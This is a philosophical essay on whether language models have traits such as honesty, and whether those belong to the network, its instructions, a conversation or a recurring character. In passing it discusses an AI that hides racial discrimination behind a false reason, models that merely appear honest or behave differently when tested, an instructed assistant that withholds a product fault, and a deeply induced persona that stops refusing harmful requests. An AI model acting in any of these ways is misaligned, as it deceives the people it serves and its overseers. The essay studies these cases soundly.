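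The coherence standard for beliefs applies only partly to traits. A measurement of a model's generosity should not change when someone rewords the request but keeps its meaning. But traits have no equivalent of the rule that someone who believes each of two statements should also believe that both are true.

Accuracy has no direct equivalent for generosity, which cannot be true or false as a belief can. For emotions, Zare proposes replacing accuracy with appropriateness, meaning whether the emotion fits the situation. Deciding this takes a moral judgement, which cannot be read off a model's activations. That seems right for a virtue. A tester who only wants to know whether a model is generous can more simply check that the internal readings match the model's conduct in cases where she already knows how it behaves. Her internal evidence then depends on behavioural evidence, as a polariscope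 reading does.

### Perfect access and electric fish

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, because these states carry information, affect what the models write, and meet the other main conditions philosophers have set for representation. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. But they think it should be easier to establish mental states in models by looking inside them than by observing their conduct, because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (quoted in Friedman and Duede 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*).

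Herrmann and Levinstein give further reasons for examining a model's internal states. An economist can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering her bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. They also imagine a model that interviews job applicants, rejects one because of her race, and gives a respectable reason instead. Its internal states might reveal the discrimination, but its explanation would not.

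Researchers have perfect access to a model only in the sense that they can read and change every number in it, which doesn't mean they understand what the numbers represent. The claim that behavioural evidence is scarce was more plausible in 2024, when most models only produced text. Models now run code and send emails, and researchers can put the same model through thousands of trials, which they can't do with a person.

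Friedman and Duede argue that findings about a model's internals are too fragile to rely on unless researchers also test its behaviour across many contexts. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with the rest of her case, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. To tell whether she believes it, we would have to change the context or the stakes, for instance by seeing whether she would let the client look after her children. A probe that only separates true sentences from false ones would not distinguish belief from acceptance. The same problem applies to honesty, because an honest model and one disposed only to appear honest may both have some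 state that produces truthful answers in tests.

They also use an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied their responses to signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. This led them to test narrow signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

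Friedman and Duede think that research on models should likewise start from behaviour and vary the prompt, the tools, the history of the conversation and the model's training. In a 2025 study they describe, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them act on related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. From the models' behaviour alone, the researchers found that both stated views and choices shifted after the models had argued about a subject or read about it at length.

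The forgiveness vector supports Friedman and Duede, because only the model's choices showed that the vector didn't do what it seemed to do. But the examples of the barrister and the fish are reasons to combine behavioural and internal evidence, not to prefer behaviour. A researcher could change the stakes while recording the activations, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal states is worth doing.

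They acknowledge that their own method is also limited, because good conduct in one context does not guarantee good conduct in another. Internal evidence could help here, just as examining a calculator's circuits helps an engineer predict its answers to sums nobody has tried. If researchers found that one internal state produced a model's truthful answers in every context they had tested, and that it worked the same way whether or not the model recognised a test, they would have a much better reason to expect truthful answers in a new context. None of the experiments described here has established this for honesty.

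### Whether character needs a body, a past and a self

Zare thinks that even the best evidence of this kind would not show that a model has a character. She defines character as a stable, integrated organisation of dispositions to feel, which people can judge to be good, bad or neutral. On her view, it requires bodily regulation, continuity over time and an integrated self-model, which current language models mostly lack. She says these are sufficient together, but admits that their necessity is "argued rather than demonstrated".

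A system without flesh can meet the demand for bodily regulation if it has to keep certain variables within limits to go on working, and if these variables affect what it attends to and does. Battery charge would count, and so would a computing budget that really runs out. Zare argues that without such variables nothing is at stake for the system itself. She considers the objection that a written description of a low battery could play the same causal role, and replies that a system can ignore a description but not a flat battery. She would accept that a system met the condition if it could not ignore the description either.

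This is a substantive argument about what it takes for something to matter to a system, but it does much less to show that character depends on having such stakes. Kant's shopkeeper has plenty at stake in charging fair prices, which is why we hesitate to call him honest. Someone who hates deceiving people may hate it just as much when her own safety and comfort are not involved. Zare's definition makes feeling part of character, so the argument is weaker for traits that involve little feeling, as honesty may, than for compassion.

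Zare's case for continuity starts from particular emotions. A person can regret only what she has done, and she resents an injury because she remembers it. People also become courageous by facing danger repeatedly. Zare argues that a stored record of past conversations would not be enough unless past events changed how the system evaluated new ones. This is convincing about regret and resentment. But the point about courage concerns how people acquire a trait, and someone may keep a trait without adding to her history. A man who cannot form new memories after a brain injury may still be kind to his nurses, even though he never remembers having met them.

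The self-model is supposed to make a system's stakes and history its own. Pride and shame clearly need something like this, because one is proud or ashamed of oneself. For values, Zare requires that they influence conduct across superficial changes, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the system's other commitments. These requirements describe a lasting trait well, but a system might meet them without representing itself at all. She allows that the "model" could be any organisation that makes some states the agent's own, not only a representation. This makes the self-model condition easier to accept, but it is then hard to say which systems with stable values would fail it.

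So she gives good reasons to accept each condition for some emotions, but largely assumes that what holds for shame or regret holds for character in general.

Zare also takes the persona-vector experiments to suggest that a model's personality is an adjustable setting and not a commitment that the model maintains. This inference is too quick, because alcohol, drugs and brain injuries can change people's characters, and we don't conclude that those people had no commitments before. Giving way easily under ordinary pressure would count against a commitment. A 2024 study that she cites, by Grgur Kovač and colleagues, is more relevant because it found that the values models expressed became less stable as conversations got longer.

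She proposes an experiment that would test this more directly. Researchers would steer a model away from its usual conduct for some time, stop, and see whether it returned to that conduct in situations that did not repeat the original instructions. They would compare it with a second model that behaved identically in ordinary tests for a different reason, such as an instruction in its prompt. If both models recovered equally well, the experiment would not have distinguished them. If only the first model recovered, that would be evidence that its trained disposition was the more stable of the two. The researchers would still have to judge whether the conduct it returned to was good, because a cruel disposition can also be stable.

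## What the traits of a language model belong to

The second model in Zare's proposed experiment would behave well only because of an instruction in its prompt. Whether it would have a good disposition depends on whether "it" means the network that the developer trained, which doesn't contain the instruction, or the product that people talk to, which does. Lewis requires the causal basis of a disposition to be intrinsic to its bearer, so we have to decide what counts as the model before we can say whether its honesty has such a basis.

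It is easy to say what is fragile when a pane of glass is, but harder to say what has the traits of a language model. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, shows how ordinary language hides this difficulty. Someone who claims "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down" has not specified which process is afraid, when that process began, or which later process would be the same one. Khadangi borrows Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories but still asks where the University is. Similarly, a network, a database, a search tool and some scheduling software may jointly produce a single voice that uses the word "I". Khadangi is writing about consciousness, but anyone who calls the voice honest also faces the question of what the trait belongs to.

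### Four possible bearers

Suppose a kettle shop lets customers ask a language model questions. A customer who calls the assistant honest might be talking about any of four things.

The *trained network* consists of the weights and the design that determines how a computer uses them. It is the same in every shop that rents it. The *instructed network* is that network together with the instructions the shop places before each conversation, usually called a system prompt. A *conversation* is the instructed network answering one customer's questions, including everything the customer and the network have written so far. The *character* is the polite, well-informed assistant that customers meet in one conversation after another.

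A language model's traits are unlikely to belong to the computers that run it. *Where is the Mind?* explains that one chip may process many conversations at once, and that successive replies in one conversation may come from machines thousands of miles apart. Because a chip can be answering a kettle shop and a crime novelist at the same time, it has no steady manner of its own.

### Two copies under different instructions

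Suppose the shop runs two copies of one network. It instructs one to mention any known fault in a product, and the other to mention faults only if a customer asks about them directly. When a customer asks each copy whether a kettle is any good, the frank copy tells her that the lid leaks, and the discreet copy praises the colour.

The shop's two networks are exact duplicates. Models choose their words partly at random, but in tests on open-weight models, Khadangi found that a copy of a model's working state behaved identically to the original as long as both used the same random numbers. If duplicates always have the same dispositions, as Lewis thought, then so do the shop's two networks, although only one warns customers.

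We could say that both networks are disposed to mention faults, and that the discreet copy's instructions *mask* the disposition, as packing masks a glass's fragility. Alternatively, the disposition may be *extrinsic*. The frank copy would then have it only while it has its instructions, just as a key can open a door only while the door keeps its lock. Or we could attribute the disposition to the network and its instructions together. The two combinations are not duplicates, because their instructions differ, so one can be intrinsically disposed to mention faults while the other is not.

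Now suppose the shop deletes both sets of instructions. The copies will behave alike whichever description is correct, because nothing is left to distinguish them. If the discreet copy's instructions were only masking a disposition, both copies will mention the leaking lid. If the frank copy's disposition depended on its instructions, neither will. The description in terms of wholes yields no prediction here, because those wholes no longer exist.

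The result might also be mixed. Suppose the frank copy used to mention the lid 95 per cent of the time and the discreet copy 2 per cent, and both now mention it 40 per cent of the time. The network would then have a weak disposition of its own, which one set of instructions strengthened and the other masked.

Deleting the instructions can show whether they were masking anything. But we can't use this kind of experiment to decide whether a disposition is an extrinsic one of the network or an intrinsic one of the whole, meaning the network together with its instructions. Both descriptions fit the same replies and differ only over whether the instructions are part of what has the disposition. We can choose between them according to what we need to know. A customer deals only with the whole. The developer, who rents the same network to a hundred shops, needs to know what the network contributes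 in each of them. That includes its general disposition to follow its instructions, which both copies share.

An unpacked glass is in an ordinary state, but it is less clear that a network without instructions is. The network always receives some text, and a blank where the instructions usually go is just another input, one for which the developer may have trained a particular manner. So what the network does without instructions doesn't necessarily show what it is really like. And if the bearer is the shop's whole product, the order to keep quiet is part of that product, just as the lactase Jim's body makes is part of him. On that view the order doesn't mask the product's frankness, because the product isn't frank.

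Deleting the instructions halfway through a conversation is a worse test, because the assistant's earlier replies keep influencing its later ones. *Where is the Mind?* reports a small experiment using a conversation that had gradually led an open-weight model, Qwen 3 32B, to describe itself as conscious. The researchers left the text alone but altered the internal results the model had stored for its earlier replies, shifting them by about 15 per cent towards its usual manner as an assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". The result is preliminary, but it suggests that in a long conversation the model's conduct is based partly on the states stored during the conversation.

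Some evidence suggests that an assistant's own dispositions persist during shallow role-play, as they would if the part were a mask, but that deeper changes replace them. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Berczi and Kim (2026) found that an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model in which they had induced the character more deeply did not. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that playing historical figures left models' internal representations of what is true largely intact.

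### Birch's argument that nobody is there throughout

The shop's customer will probably feel that one assistant has been with her from her first question to her last. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto" (2025) that this is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his main reason, that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". A data centre in Vancouver may handle one step, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the next. Many models are also *mixtures of experts*, which switch between sub-networks.

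Birch thinks that only the written record links one step to the next, and that this is not enough for a lasting mind, just as a set of clinical notes doesn't turn a doctor and her successor into one person. He thinks users read a lasting mind into the conversation, much as people can't help seeing the moving triangles in a well-known animation as characters with goals. He allows that there might be flickers of consciousness within single steps, but denies that the companion who seems to be present throughout exists.

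The point about mixtures of experts is weaker than it sounds, because switching between sub-networks is part of how one network operates. *Where is the Mind?* explains that the network activates a new selection of sub-networks for each token, but that they all work on the same list of numbers and share the layers that bring in information from earlier tokens. The switching doesn't divide the network, just as using different parts of the brain for faces and for names doesn't divide a person.

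The written record is also not the only link. While a model writes, it keeps drawing on internal results that it stored for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on

> 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections to the hundred tokens before it, each carrying 128 numbers. (The 8 and the 80 come from the model's design.) When a conversation moves to another data centre, the new computer usually has to rebuild these results from the transcript, but because it uses the same weights they come out almost identical. Birch could answer that rebuilding a state is not the same as remembering, and he may be right if the question is whether a single conscious subject persists.

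Birch's argument matters much less for traits. Suppose a hotel replaces the vase in its lobby every night with an exact duplicate. Guests who know that yesterday's vase was fragile still have good reason to be careful today. Similarly, a customer can rely on the assistant's frankness if every reply comes from the same network under the same instructions, whether or not any one thing lasts through the conversation. The argument matters more for blame, because it would be strange to resent a computer in Texas for a misleading reply that another computer produced in Virginia.

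### Keeling and Street on characters as patterns

Keeling and Street also appeal to duplicates. They think that if the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, the two would be psychologically continuous. But their main objection is that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They locate it in the conversation, where the user and the network each predict what the other will do, and they argue that it is a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

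Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a language model to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a rambling bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do by thinking about what she wants. But he can predict it at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and knows how the queen is supposed to behave. Thinking about Roberta also helps when she forgets her part and they have to stop to discuss the rules. So there is no need to count the queen as an extra mind. Keeling and Street argue that nobody plays a language model's character as Roberta plays the queen, because several networks may contribute to one conversation, and even a single network has no coherent personality apart from the characters it produces.

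They also deny that the user invents the character the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* (2000) invents a personality for a volleyball called Wilson. If the castaway's brother joined him on the island and each had to predict Wilson's behaviour, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could show either of them wrong. But two customers who disagreed about whether the shop's assistant would mention a leaking lid could find out by asking it.

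This is a good argument that the assistant's traits are not just in the customer's imagination. It is less clear that the argument refutes Birch, who can accept that the replies are predictable and still deny that one lasting subject gives them. Keeling and Street use Dennett's theory to infer minds from predictable patterns, and they leave open whether that theory is true. But calling the assistant frank, in the sense of being disposed to mention faults, doesn't require the theory, because even things without minds, such as panes of glass, have dispositions.

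For the same reason, their argument that no mind lies behind the character does not show that the network lacks dispositions. They call a character "merely potential" if a network could produce it but never has, much as Alvarez denies that a woman is brave if she has never shown courage. That may be right about the character, but the network is already disposed to produce it in a suitable conversation. If a certain line of questioning would turn the assistant hostile, that is true of the network before anybody has tried it, and the developer needs to find it out.

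### Chalmers on threads

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than a particular computer or the trained network. He rules out the network because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a reply to Birch, repeats his comparison with an online shopping basket, which is stored across computers around the world but is real enough that the customer has to pay for what she puts in it.

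Some services switch networks during a conversation, for instance to send a hard question to a more powerful one. Chalmers holds that the same quasi-agent survives the switch, because the new network receives the record of the conversation. He calls a series of networks linked in this way a *thread*.

*Where is the Mind?* objects that a new network receives the earlier words but not the states behind them. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that a state representing "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different network had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had to form its own plan and might have ended the line with "habit".

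The objection is more serious for traits than for the topic of a conversation, which a new network can pick up from the transcript. Suppose that a cautious network answers a customer's first five questions and a reckless one answers the sixth. The thread continues and nobody has written anything unusual in it, but its dispositions have changed. A thread can therefore have traits only in the way that a shop can, being honest under one manager and dishonest under the next. Explaining why a thread is honest now requires looking at the network that is currently running it.

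### How training selects a character

Many users would say that they meet the same character in every conversation, even though it remembers nothing of the others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage of training, a network learns to continue text by all sorts of people, and so learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then draws out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the network is writing. The account is also meant to explain why assistants can seem so human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

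Roberta plays the queen because she wants to enjoy the game. *The persona selection model* denies that the network similarly uses the Assistant for goals of its own, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

If it is right, the shop's instructions help determine which of the characters the network can already produce will appear. The instructions would be more like the blow that breaks a glass than the structure that makes it fragile, and much of the basis of the character's traits would be intrinsic to the trained network.

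*Where is the Mind?* describes a study by Lu and colleagues (2026) that provides some evidence for this. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, while it took eight in one of the other models and nineteen in the other. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. When the researchers added this direction to versions of the models from before post-training, those versions also favoured helpful human characters. So post-training seems to have built on something that was already there. But this is a single study of fairly small models, and it doesn't show that the characters have sharp boundaries.

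*Where is the Mind?* takes seriously the idea that a single mind might be present wherever a network produces the same character. Suppose a user grows attached to an unusual character over a long conversation, loses her account, and later gets the same network to behave that way again. She may well feel that the character has returned. The obvious objection is that the two conversations share no memories, and that the character may believe something in one that it denies in the other.

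This is a serious objection to counting one *mind*, but traits are different. We can call a make of car reliable even though there are a million of them and some break down. We mean that cars built to that design are reliable, and each car's reliability depends on its own parts. "Claude is honest" can work the same way. If so, the character is a type, and the basis of its honesty must lie in each conversation, in the weights and text that together produce the replies.

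### People who depend on their surroundings

Human character may also depend on things outside the person. In 1998 Chalmers and the British philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg apply this idea to character in "The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses" (2017). They accept the situationists' point that a person's internal dispositions are often too easily swayed by moods and bystanders to count as virtues. They conclude that a lasting, morally significant disposition sometimes has part of its basis outside the person. Character is *embedded* if it depends on a person's surroundings, and *extended* if those surroundings are part of it.

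Suppose a builder gives customers honest estimates as long as her business partner reads them first. He asks awkward questions, she has come to enjoy having good answers, and neither would pad a bill in front of the other. If her character is embedded, the honesty is hers, but she couldn't keep it up without him. If it is extended, the honesty belongs partly to the pair. Lewis would presumably treat her case like that of Willie, who was dangerous to bother because of his big brother, and say that any disposition based in both partners belongs to the pair.

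On any of these descriptions, the disposition is real while the partnership lasts. A customer who hasn't yet asked for an estimate would get an honest one if she did, and she can rely on that. But the builder's honesty isn't portable, since it may not survive her partner's retirement. Portability is a matter of degree, because everyone's character depends on something, if only on enough sleep and an undamaged brain, and the builder might go on giving honest estimates for years out of habit. A trait that a language model gets from its instructions can disappear in the next conversation if somebody edits them, while one that it gets from its training stays with the weights wherever they are used.

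A partner can be part of someone's honesty, but a cashier and the camera over his till don't make an honest pair, even though together they produce correct change. The partner and the camera are both external, but the partner sustains the builder's own interest in getting the figures right, whereas the camera only makes the cashier afraid of being caught. A trait is not less real just because it depends on a person's surroundings, but it is if those surroundings supply the wrong motive.

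It is hard to tell which of these the instruction to mention faults resembles. It may lead the network to give weight to the customer's interests in general, or only to apply a rule about faults. The shop could learn more by selling a faultless kettle with a misleading guarantee, which the instruction doesn't cover, and seeing whether the assistant warns customers.
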